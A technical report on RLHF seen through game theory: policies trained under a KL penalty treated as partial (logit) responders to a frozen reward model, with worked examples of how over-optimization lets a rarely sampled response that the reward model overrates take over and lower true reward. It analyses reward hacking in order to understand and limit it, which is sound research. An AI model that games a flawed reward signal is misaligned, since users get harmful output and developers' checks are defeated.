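# Equilibria when a KL-regularized policy does not fully best-respond to its reward model

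## Policies, reward models and what it means to respond fully or partly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response people preferred. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model toward responses with high scores. The scores are imperfect, so enough optimization against them tends to produce responses that score well but that nobody wants.

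A game-theoretic analysis treats the choice of a reward model and the choice of a language model as moves in a game, in order to find the game's equilibria. Such analyses often assume that the language model fully maximizes its reward model's score. Actual training procedures stop short of that, usually by design, and how far short they stop affects how much damage a flawed score can do.

### Training against a reward model

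In this literature, a policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions. The reward model gives each response a number, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the response's value to the people whose judgments the reward model imitates. Developers care about the true reward, but it is never observed in ordinary training. Some experiments use a second model's score in its place, which researchers call the gold reward.

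Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, write the standard training objective as follows. For each prompt, choose the policy π that maximizes

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ reference policy).

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / ref(y) ), summed over all responses y.

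The KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. Practitioners often call it a distance, although it is not one in the strict mathematical sense. In this direction, it most heavily penalizes putting substantial probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so training code samples responses from the current policy and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β means stronger optimization.

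Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization of the reward model. The symptoms Lambert lists are fairly crude: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer.

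### Reward model and policy as players

This becomes a game if one player, a designer, chooses a reward model and the other, a training algorithm, chooses a policy. Neither the reward model nor the policy needs aims of its own, because a player is only a set of options and a payoff that ranks them.

A best response is a strategy that earns the highest possible payoff given what the other player does. If the policy's payoff is its expected proxy reward, the full best response puts all the probability on the response with the highest score, or spreads it among several that tie for highest, because expected reward is a weighted average of the scores.

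In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an approximate equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε by doing so. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 3, but either could earn 5 by defecting alone. Mutual cooperation is therefore an approximate equilibrium only if ε is at least 2.

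In the usual RLHF pipeline, developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy against it. Stackelberg equilibrium describes this order better than Nash equilibrium, which treats the moves as simultaneous. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, anticipating how the follower will respond after observing it. The commitment is credible here because the reward model's weights are frozen.

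A leader can gain a lot by moving first. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the follower earns 1 if it matches the leader's choice between two actions and nothing otherwise. The leader earns 2 from its first action and 1 from its second, plus 2 more if the follower takes the follower's second action. The leader's first action is always better for it, so in simultaneous play it takes that action, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing each action with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between its own two actions. The leader then earns 3.5 on average if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes.

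Researchers differ on who the players are and who moves first. Wang and colleagues make the provider of the reward model the leader and the language model the follower. Garrido-Merchán does much the same, with a designer who commits to both the reward model and the penalty coefficient. In other work that Wang and colleagues survey, the policy leads and the reward model follows, which makes most sense where developers keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Other researchers look for a Nash equilibrium between the policy and a rival policy, with no reward model among the players. When the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, it is natural to treat the reward model's provider as the leader and the policy as the follower.

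### Two meanings of exploitability

Game theorists use the word exploitability for the gain a player could still make by deviating. Garrido-Merchán reserves it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and gives the sum over all players its usual name, NashConv. Apply the idea to a policy that faces a fixed reward model and it becomes

highest available proxy reward − the policy's expected proxy reward.

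A plainer name for this quantity is the shortfall in proxy reward. The full best response has a shortfall of zero.

People who worry about flawed reward models use "exploitability" differently, to mean the true reward lost because the policy favors responses that the reward model overrates. This report uses that sense from here on. The two quantities can easily move in opposite directions. Training that removes the last of the shortfall concentrates the policy on whatever the reward model scores highest, and if that score is an error, the loss of true reward is then at its worst. So "low exploitability" in a game theory paper doesn't guarantee that little true reward is lost, and may be a bad sign. A shortfall of zero doesn't imply harm either, because if the reward model is right about its top-scoring response, the full best response is what the designer wanted.

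Regularization creates a second ambiguity, about which payoff defines a best response. Both Wang and colleagues and Garrido-Merchán describe the KL-penalized policy as the follower's best response, which is true for the penalized objective but not for the proxy reward alone. In an example from the monograph, a player chooses among three actions with values 1, 0.5 and 0, and receives a bonus for spreading its probability among them (an entropy bonus, with weight 1). The player maximizes the total by taking the best action only 50.6 percent of the time. It cannot improve on the objective with the bonus, but its average raw value is about 0.66, which is 0.34 below the maximum. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring deviation gains on the game without the bonus. By that standard, a policy that has converged perfectly under a KL penalty is still a partial responder, because it moves toward higher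 proxy reward without reaching the full best response.

### Quantal response

The standard model of partial response came from the study of human players. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied statistical models of noisy choice to games and fitted the result to experimental data. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain the construction step by step.

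Take a player with two actions whose expected payoffs are u₁ and u₂. The player perceives each payoff with a random disturbance added, and picks whichever action looks better. Divide the disturbances by a number λ, the precision, so that a large λ means little noise. The player then takes the first action whenever the second disturbance exceeds the first by less than λ(u₁ − u₂). The probability of that event depends on how the disturbances are distributed. If they are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, their difference follows a logistic curve, and the choice probabilities take the logit form, which extends to any number of actions:

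probability of action i = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ).

At λ = 0, payoffs have no effect and every action is equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the player's behavior approaches a full best response. In between, the higher an action's expected payoff, the more likely the player is to choose it. In matching pennies, for example, a player who wins 1 by matching and loses 1 otherwise expects 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails against an opponent who chooses heads 70 percent of the time. Garrido-Merchán computes the player's probability of choosing heads as 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.690 at λ = 1 and 0.982 at λ = 5.

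A quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player responds in this noisy way to the others' actual choice probabilities. Each player's noise affects the others' responses, so the probabilities must be mutually consistent. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists, and that in the logit version it approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero. When noise remains, the predictions can differ noticeably from Nash. In one prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues work through, cooperation always yields a lower payoff than defection, so players never cooperate in the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium, they cooperate about 15 percent of the time at λ = 0.4 and almost never at λ = 4.

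Critics have objected that with enough freedom in choosing the disturbances, the theory can fit any behavior. Goeree and colleagues reply that the usual assumption of independent and identically distributed disturbances rules out many behaviors. For instance, under this assumption a player can never choose the worse of two actions more than half the time.

Language models break that restriction at once. A reference policy may give a mediocre response nine times in ten and an excellent one hardly ever, and light training will not reverse the order. The logit response of a language model therefore starts from the reference policy and not from equal probabilities:

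π(y) = ref(y) × exp( proxy reward of y / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The penalized objective has this policy as its unique solution, and 1/β does the work of the precision λ. In the language of noisy payoffs, each response begins with a fixed handicap of β × ln ref(y), and the disturbances come on top. The limit of full best response survives the change, as long as the reference policy gives the top-scoring response some probability. The limit of random play becomes the reference policy itself, which is a far better place to start than a uniform choice over all possible text.

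When the reward model is frozen, its scores do not depend on what the policy does, so the formula gives the policy's response in one step and there is no equilibrium to solve for. There is one to solve for when someone chooses the reward model in anticipation of the policy's response, or retrains it afterward.

### Commitment against a logit follower

In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that maximizes its own payoff, given that the follower will answer with a noisy logit response. *Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) defines the follower's response as the unique solution of a problem regularized with an entropy bonus. As the weight on the bonus goes to zero, the follower becomes fully rational.

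*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with this noise, the equilibrium exists without any rule for breaking ties. A logit response is always unique and shifts smoothly with the commitment, so the leader's payoff has no jumps and reaches a maximum. The same smoothness means that ties are no longer broken in the leader's favor, as they were in the commitment game above. At the half-and-half lottery, a logit follower is indifferent and splits evenly between its actions whatever its precision, so the leader earns 2.5 instead of 3.5. The leader does better by moving away from the tie. If the follower's precision is 10, the leader's best lottery picks the first action about 32 percent of the time and earns roughly 3.27; at a precision of 100, the figures are 47 percent and 3.47.

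The climb toward 3.5 is an instance of a general result. Rahman and colleagues show that in any finite two-player game, the leader's quantal Stackelberg value converges to its ordinary Stackelberg value as the follower's precision grows, provided the leader can get arbitrarily close to the ordinary value with commitments to which the follower has a single best response. The theorem covers only the value, and the leader's best commitment against a very precise follower need not resemble its best commitment against a perfect one.

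### How language models respond partly

Three common practices, often combined, make a language model a partial responder. Developers can train it under a KL penalty, where β governs how far the policy moves from the reference policy. They can stop training before the policy maximizes its objective. Or they can leave its weights unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Only training to convergence under the KL penalty yields the logit response by construction. Early stopping and best-of-n sampling may approximate a logit response closely or hardly at all, so a theorem about logit followers does not automatically cover them.

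### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. One is ordinary, one is good, and one is an exploit, a harmful response that the reward model scores highest.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −5 |

The reward model scores the first two responses exactly right, and these make up 99.9 percent of what the reference policy produces. A developer who checked its scores on a few hundred ordinary samples would probably find no errors.

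The reference policy earns an expected proxy reward of 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.102, which is 2.898 short of the maximum. Its expected true reward is 0.099 × 1 − 0.001 × 5 = 0.094. The full best response always picks the exploit, so its shortfall is zero and its true reward is −5.

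## The policy trained under a KL penalty

A few lines of algebra prove the logit formula for a policy trained to convergence under a KL penalty. The same algebra shows how much lower the KL-penalized objective is at any other policy, and a short extension shows when further optimization starts to lower the true reward.

### From the objective to the logit formula

Fix one prompt and write r(y) for the proxy reward of response y. With the KL divergence written out, the penalized objective is

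J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ref(y) ).

If π(y) rises slightly, J changes at the rate

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) − β.

Probabilities must sum to one, so an increase for one response has to come out of another. As long as two responses have different rates, shifting probability toward the one with the higher rate raises J. At the maximum, all the rates are therefore equal, which means that r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) is the same number c for every response. Solving for π(y) gives ref(y) exp( (r(y) − c) / β ), and these values add up to one only if exp(c/β) equals Z = Σ ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ). Hence

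π_β(y) = ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z, with c = β ln Z.

The trained policy's odds between any two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). If one response scores 3 points higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 20 when β is 1 and by about 403 when β is 0.5. A response that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever its score.

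### What any other policy loses

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln( π_β(y) / ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Now substitute this for r(y) in the objective of an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

A policy's objective value is β ln Z minus β times its KL divergence from π_β. That divergence is zero for π_β and positive for every other policy, so π_β is the unique maximizer, with value β ln Z. In the three-response example with β at 1, β ln Z is 0.173. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and its objective value is 0.102. This is 0.071 below the maximum, which equals its KL divergence from π_β.

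Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove the same identity for games between two KL-regularized players and combine it with a bound on how far a logit policy moves when its inputs change. Applied to reward models, the bound implies that if two of them differ by at most δ on every response, the KL divergence between the policies trained on them at the same β is at most δ²/(2β²) nats. By the identity, training on the wrong reward model lowers the regularized objective by at most δ²/(2β).

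This quadratic dependence is why KL-regularized learning can need less data. An estimate from n samples typically has an error of order 1/√n, and squaring it gives a loss of order 1/n. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² when ε is small enough and the reference policy has sufficient coverage.

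Both conditions matter for exploitability. The guarantees concern the regularized objective and assume that the data cover the responses a good policy would have to compare. In the example, a few hundred reference samples would probably miss the exploit, where the reward model is wrong by 8 points. The bound above is then weak, because δ is the largest error on any response, however rare.

### How much proxy reward the penalty gives up

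The converged policy's shortfall in proxy reward has a simple upper bound. Let π* be the full best response. Since π_β maximizes J, it does at least as well on J as π* does, and rearranging that inequality gives

highest proxy reward − expected proxy reward of π_β ≤ β × KL(π* ‖ ref).

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives this proof for multi-step decision problems, where the bound had long been standard. The proof uses no particular property of the reward or the KL divergence, so another penalty would give a bound of the same form.

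When a single response has the highest score, KL(π* ‖ ref) is −ln of that response's reference probability. For the exploit, this is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats. At β = 1, the bound on the shortfall is therefore 6.91, which is uninformative because even the untrained reference policy has a shortfall of only 2.898. The bound falls below 2.898 once β is less than about 0.42. At β = 0.25, the bound is 1.73 and the actual shortfall is 0.08.

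The problem is much worse for long texts. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes generation by a branching factor B, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, and equates the number of likely texts of N tokens with B^N. Each such text then has a probability near B^−N under the reference policy, so a policy that always produces the same one lies about N ln B nats from the reference. With 500 tokens and two plausible choices at each, that is 347 nats. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 in its RLHF runs, with rewards normalized to a standard deviation of one. With these coefficients, the bound permits a shortfall of 3.5 or 6.9 standard deviations. If the best text scored five standard deviations above the reference average, the reference policy itself would satisfy the looser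 bound.

No one needs the policy to find one exact text, though, and the bound improves a great deal when the comparison is with a set of texts. Müller and Cayci show that the closest distribution confined to a set of responses is the reference policy restricted to that set and renormalized. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln of the set's total reference probability. Take the set of all responses that score at least s. The same argument as before gives

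expected proxy reward of π_β ≥ s − β × ln( 1 / reference probability of scoring at least s ).

Suppose one reference sample in a million reaches the score s. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so at β = 0.02 the converged policy must score, on average, no more than 0.28 standard deviations below s. Convergence therefore requires very strong optimization even with a penalty coefficient in the range that researchers use. The policy's typical response scores about as high as a one-in-a-million reference sample, and developers have probably never checked the reward model at such scores. Actual training runs may stop well before this point.

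The linear bound is also loose for small β. Müller and Cayci prove that the shortfall eventually shrinks like exp(−Δ/β), and that no faster exponential rate is possible. In a single-step problem, Δ is the difference in score between the best response and the next best. The exponential is multiplied by a factor that grows as a power of 1/β. In their upper bound, the exponent of that power is the KL divergence of the best response from the reference policy, so the exponential decline starts at a smaller β when this divergence is large.

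In the example, the good response is 99 times as likely as the exploit under the reference policy, but the exploit scores 2 points higher. After training, the odds of the good response against the exploit are therefore 99 × exp(−2/β). At β = 0.5, the good response is still favored 1.8 to 1. At β = 0.25, the exploit is favored 30 to 1, and at β = 0.1, the probability of the good response is about 2 in 10 million.

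With natural text, Δ is likely to be tiny, because changing a comma in the best response may hardly change its score. If Δ is 0.001 and β is 0.01, then exp(−Δ/β) is about 0.9, so it has barely fallen from 1. This doesn't make exploitation less of a concern, because two versions of an exploit that differ only by a comma do the same harm.

### When more optimization lowers the true reward

Everything so far concerns the score that the policy is trained on. To see what happens to the true reward t(y), write λ for 1/β and differentiate the logarithm of the logit formula with respect to λ:

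d ln π_β(y) / dλ = r(y) − E[r],

where E is the average under the current policy. Each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the policy's present average. Multiply by π_β(y) t(y) and add up over all responses:

d E[t] / dλ = E[t r] − E[t] E[r] = Cov(t, r).

As the penalty weakens, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy. It rises as long as the policy's responses with higher proxy reward tend to have higher true reward. Over-optimization starts where the covariance turns negative. For the expected proxy reward, the rate is the variance of the proxy reward, which cannot be negative, so the expected proxy reward never falls.

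Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the point where this covariance is zero to choose how hard to optimize when sampling from a fixed model. Their procedure needs a set of responses, collected once, with both proxy and true scores. Where people can supply such a set, the same check would work for a policy in training.

The covariance also shows which errors are dangerous. If the proxy reward r is the true reward t plus an error, then Cov(t, r) equals the variance of r minus the covariance of the error with r. Errors uncorrelated with r do not by themselves reverse the trend. The true reward falls once the covariance of the error with r exceeds the variance of r, so that high proxy rewards mostly reflect large errors.

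Here is the example at several values of β. The next-to-last column shows what the true reward would be if the reward model gave the exploit its correct score of −5.

| β | KL from reference (nats) | Probability of exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | True reward with correct scores | Cov(t, r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
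| 2 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.153 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.277 | 0.142 | 0.230 | −0.066 |
| 0.5 | 1.198 | 0.198 | 0.954 | −0.632 | 0.448 | −2.011 |
| 0.25 | 6.550 | 0.963 | 2.920 | −4.782 | 0.857 | −0.446 |

As β falls from 2, the true reward rises from 0.132 to a peak of 0.146 at β ≈ 1.18, where the policy has moved just 0.07 nats from the reference. At β = 1 the true reward is 0.142, which is still higher than at β = 2, but it is already falling and the covariance is negative. By β = 0.78 the policy is worse than the reference, and at β = 0.5 its true reward is −0.63.

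Exploitation starts before true reward peaks. At β = 2 the policy has improved on the reference, but it gets 0.021 less true reward than it would with correct scores. This loss is 0.088 at β = 1 and 1.08 at β = 0.5. True reward can therefore rise while the loss from the reward model's error grows, and it peaks when that loss begins to grow faster than the gains from the good response.

The reference policy would not have given a clear warning, because true and proxy reward have a correlation of 0.70 under it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation, where a policy optimized for a proxy learns to leave cars standing indefinitely on highway on-ramps, something human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy tracks the true reward well for ordinary driving, but the correlation fails in situations that the base policy almost never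 reaches.

The covariance can change sign more than once, so a peak in the true reward may be only a local one. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point under a broad class of methods that includes logit policies, but this does not hold in general. Take four responses with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻³ : 10⁻¹² : 10⁻²⁷. As β falls, nearly all the probability moves from each response to the next, and the true reward goes from about 0 to about 1, back to about 0, and then up towards 1.

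### The penalty as Bayesian inference

A KL-trained policy solves the penalized problem exactly. The derivation above involves no noise, limit on computation or failure to perceive a payoff, so "boundedly rational", the economists' term for noisy responders, fits the policy awkwardly.

Korbak and colleagues (2022) identify that problem as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior. The evidence is the statement that the response is optimal, and the probability of that statement given response y is proportional to exp( r(y) / β ). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the prior times this likelihood, renormalized, which is π_β. By the identity for J(π), maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π_β). Training therefore amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence to it.

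One can carry out the inference literally by drawing a response from the reference policy and keeping it with probability exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β ), where r_max is the highest score. The kept responses follow π_β exactly. In the example at β = 1, this procedure always keeps the exploit, and it keeps the good response 13.5 percent of the time and the ordinary one 5 percent of the time. Overall, it keeps about one draw in 17, compared with one in 198 at β = 0.5.

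On this view, the KL term is part of the definition of the target rather than an ad hoc restraint on optimization. Without it, the optimal policy repeats a single top-scoring text, which Korbak and colleagues hold a language model should not do even if that text really is the best. The opposing view is that a system asked for its best answer should give it. If users want variety, developers can reward it directly, and there is no particular reason to expect the reference policy to have the right kind. On that view, the KL penalty is mainly a precaution against errors in the reward model.

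The Bayesian reading offers little protection against errors in the reward model. Bayes' rule takes the likelihood as given, so an error in the score enters the posterior as if it were evidence. At β = 0.5, the exploit's score counts as evidence 403 times stronger than the ordinary response's score, entirely because of the reward model's error. A smaller β means more trust in the reward model, and nothing in the inference lowers that trust where the reward model had few training examples.

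Telling the inference that the score is uncertain makes matters worse. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score by a probability distribution over scores and work out which single number should take its place in the objective. Averaging the likelihood over the distribution gives

β ln E[ exp( r / β ) ],

which is never below the mean score. For a normal distribution it is the mean plus variance/(2β), so uncertainty raises a response's effective reward. If an adversary picks the distribution instead, and pays β times the KL divergence for departing from the stated one, the result is −β ln E[ exp( −r / β ) ], or the mean minus variance/(2β) in the normal case.

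The Bayesian and adversarial rules can produce very different policies. Suppose a developer suspects the exploit and thinks its true value is either 3 or −5 with equal probability, for a mean of −1. At β = 1, the effective reward is 2.31 under the Bayesian rule and −4.31 under the adversarial rule. The policy then chooses the exploit in 0.85 percent of responses under the Bayesian rule and in about one in 87,000 under the adversarial rule. When the score is certain, both rules return the score itself, so the policies are the same.

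Hahami and colleagues recommend the adversarial version as a defense against reward hacking, and show that several common ways of combining an ensemble of reward models are special cases of it. As β grows, the formula approaches the ensemble's mean score, and as β shrinks it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. They add that the quality of the result depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 percent, and reward models that share a flaw will give similar scores to an output that exploits it.

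### The penalty as a game against an adversary

An adversary appears even when no one has said anything about uncertainty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximizing the KL-penalized objective is equivalent to a game without any penalty. The policy maximizes its expected reward, while an imagined opponent subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response. The opponent may choose any Δ that satisfies

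Σ ref(y) exp( Δ(y) / β ) ≤ 1.

(Brekelmans and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their formula has βΔ in the exponent.)

The proof for a single step uses Jensen's inequality. For any policy π and any permitted Δ, the average of Δ(y)/β − ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) under π is at most the logarithm of the average of its exponential. The average of the exponential is at most Σ ref(y) exp( Δ(y) / β ), whose logarithm is at most zero because Δ is permitted. So the opponent can take away at most β × KL(π ‖ ref). It takes away exactly that much by choosing Δ(y) = β ln( π(y) / ref(y) ), which is permitted because the sum then equals one. The worst case over permitted perturbations is therefore the penalized objective, and the policy that does best in the worst case is π_β.

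In this game, π_β is an equilibrium strategy in the ordinary sense. Against the opponent's best choice, every response is worth the same amount, β ln Z, so changing the policy's probabilities would not increase its expected payoff. In the example at β = 1, the opponent adds 0.173 to the reward for the ordinary response and subtracts 0.827 from the good one and 2.827 from the exploit, so all three are worth 0.173. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the same behavior in a small grid world with a reward of 5 at the goal and −1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the opponent cuts the reward for stepping toward it and raises the reward for stepping toward the water.

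This makes the regularized policy an exact best response in a game with a specific opponent. The policy is also guaranteed to earn at least β ln Z under every permitted perturbation. A larger β widens the set of permitted perturbations but lowers the guaranteed amount.

The guarantee is useful only if real reward-model errors belong to the set. If they do, Δ(y) is the amount by which the reward model overrates y. Because the exponential is convex, the condition implies that the average of Δ under the reference policy is zero or less, so the opponent must offset any cuts to the reward with increases elsewhere. A reward model that is right about almost everything but badly overrates a few rare responses violates the condition at every β.

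The example has this kind of error. The reward model overrates the exploit by 8 and makes no other mistake, so the sum is 0.999 + 0.001 × exp(8/β), which always exceeds one. At β = 0.5, the guarantee would be 0.355, but the true reward is −0.63. Letting the opponent raise rewards elsewhere without limit does not always help either, because the most it can subtract from a response's reward is β times −ln of the response's reference probability. For the exploit at β = 1, that is 6.91, which is less than 8.

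A weaker guarantee survives for any error. Adding the same constant to all rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so one can shift an error until it meets the condition and then subtract the shift from the guarantee:

E[t] ≥ β ln Z − β ln Σ ref(y) exp( Δ(y) / β ).

In the example, this lower bound is 0.027 at β = 2, −1.21 at β = 1 and −4.19 at β = 0.5, while the actual values are 0.132, 0.142 and −0.63. The bound exceeds the reference policy's 0.094 only when β is above about 6. It gives no guarantee when the errors have such heavy tails that the sum diverges, a case covered in a later section.

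In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that the reference policy itself protects the trained policy. They call the penalty implicit pessimism because an action with almost no reference probability gets negligible probability in the trained policy, whatever its estimated value. In their games each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the exponential factor can raise an action's probability at a given β. With a wider range of scores or a smaller β, the factor can raise it a great deal, as in the exploit's rise from 0.1 to 20 percent.

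Experiments with language models fit the view that the penalty is useful but does not correct the reward model's errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports training runs with and without the KL term. With an ordinary reward model, the penalized policy did much better. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, the unpenalized policy did better, because the scores were already cautious and the penalty only limited how much the policy could improve.

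*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often another language model preferred a trained model's responses to a set of comparison responses. A KL penalty raised this win rate from 12.8 to 16.9 percent for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 26.3 to 52.8 percent for one with 3 billion. Gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients during training instead of distance from the reference policy, protected significantly better than the KL penalty when the reward model was weak.

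*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more sharply that a policy trained under the penalty still maximizes a flawed score, only over a smaller region. It calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and points to two large training efforts from 2025 that used none. Both efforts trained reasoning models, and at least one used rules to assign rewards. Their success is weaker evidence that the penalty is unnecessary with learned reward models, where errors on unusual responses are harder to rule out.

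## Training that stops early, and the measured rise and fall of true reward

Without a KL penalty, only a full best response to the reward model maximizes the training objective. But a run that ends after a limited number of updates usually stops well short of that, so the policy responds only partially. The strength of its response then depends on the number and size of the updates. For one idealized algorithm, these convert exactly into a KL penalty coefficient.

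### Steps in place of a penalty

The algorithm is exponentiated gradient ascent, also known as multiplicative weights. With step size η, each step sets

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) × exp( η r(y) ) / Z_k,

where r(y) is the proxy reward and Z_k makes the probabilities sum to one. Start at the reference policy and take T steps. The reward model is frozen, so every step multiplies a response's probability by the same factor before renormalizing, and the factors combine:

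π_T(y) = ref(y) × exp( ηT r(y) ) / Z.

This is the logit response with β = 1/(ηT).

Each step also solves its own KL-penalized problem, with the latest policy as the reference and 1/η as the penalty coefficient. With η = 0.1, the coefficient is 10, and ten successive steps lead to the same policy as solving one problem with a coefficient of 1.

In the three-response example with η = 0.1, the untrained policy has a true reward of 0.094. True reward peaks at 0.146 if training stops at step 8 or 9. Stopping at step 10 gives β = 1 and a true reward of 0.142. By step 13 the true reward is 0.089, lower than before training, and stopping at step 20 gives β = 0.5 and a true reward of −0.63.

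### The central path

As the steps get smaller, ηT becomes a continuous time t, and each response's log-probability changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. The logit policy obeys the same equation as 1/β grows, so t plays the same role as 1/β. Müller and Cayci prove a general version for multi-step decision problems. At every time t, a policy that follows this kind of gradient flow on the unpenalized reward exactly maximizes the reward minus 1/t times its divergence from the starting policy. These maximizers form a curve called the central path.

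The proof also covers other convex penalties. When a penalty function defines how the flow measures distance, the function's gradient changes along the flow at a constant rate equal to the reward vector, so by time t it has changed by t times that vector. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, with weight 1/t on the penalty, gives the same condition. Each penalty therefore has its own matching flow, and early stopping reproduces a KL penalty only if the algorithm measures its steps in the geometry defined by the KL divergence. Natural policy gradient does this by rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's distribution.

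Müller and Cayci show that when several responses tie for the highest score, the flow converges to the full best response with the smallest divergence from the starting policy, so the tied responses keep their reference odds. If an exploit is the only response with the highest score, the flow still converges to it.

### Why a neural network may leave the path

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm in RLHF, samples responses from the current policy and makes several gradient updates on them, while limiting how far the policy moves from the one that produced the samples. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) show in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that a version of PPO that penalizes the KL divergence from the previous policy takes exponentiated-gradient steps, provided the policy can adjust the probability of each action separately.

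A neural network cannot do that, because its parameters affect many responses at once. At best, it moves to the closest distribution it can represent, and it only approximates that distribution because PPO takes a fixed number of noisy gradient steps. Hsu and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee that allows for this approximation error, but they assume that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true for a network of fixed size.

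Most implementations of PPO use clipping instead of the penalty. Clipping removes a sample from the gradient once the probability of its action has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction indicated by its score. Hsu and colleagues tested this on a problem with 100 actions, half worth nothing, half worth about 0.5, and a single one worth 1. PPO with clipping got stuck on mediocre actions in about half of the runs, while the penalized version converged reliably. When a batch happens to miss the best action, the clipped update raises the probabilities of mediocre actions as far as clipping allows, which makes the best action even less likely to appear in the next batch. This cannot happen on the central path, because the best action's probability rises relative to every other action's at each step, even if it is never sampled.

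Natural policy gradient would keep the policy closer to the path. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it impractical for large language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Developers use ordinary gradients instead, which can take the policy far from the path.

Suppose the policy in the three-response example has one adjustable logit per response. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit at the rate π(y) × ( r(y) − E[r] ). The extra factor π(y) slows the logits of rare responses, so at the start the good response's logit rises about 31 times as fast as the exploit's. By the time the good response has 90 percent of the probability, the exploit still has only about 0.1 percent, and the true reward is about 0.89, compared with a maximum of 0.146 on the central path. The policy at that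 point is 1.8 nats from the reference, farther than the logit policy at β = 0.5, whose true reward is −0.63. The exploit eventually takes over, but that takes more than a hundred times as long.

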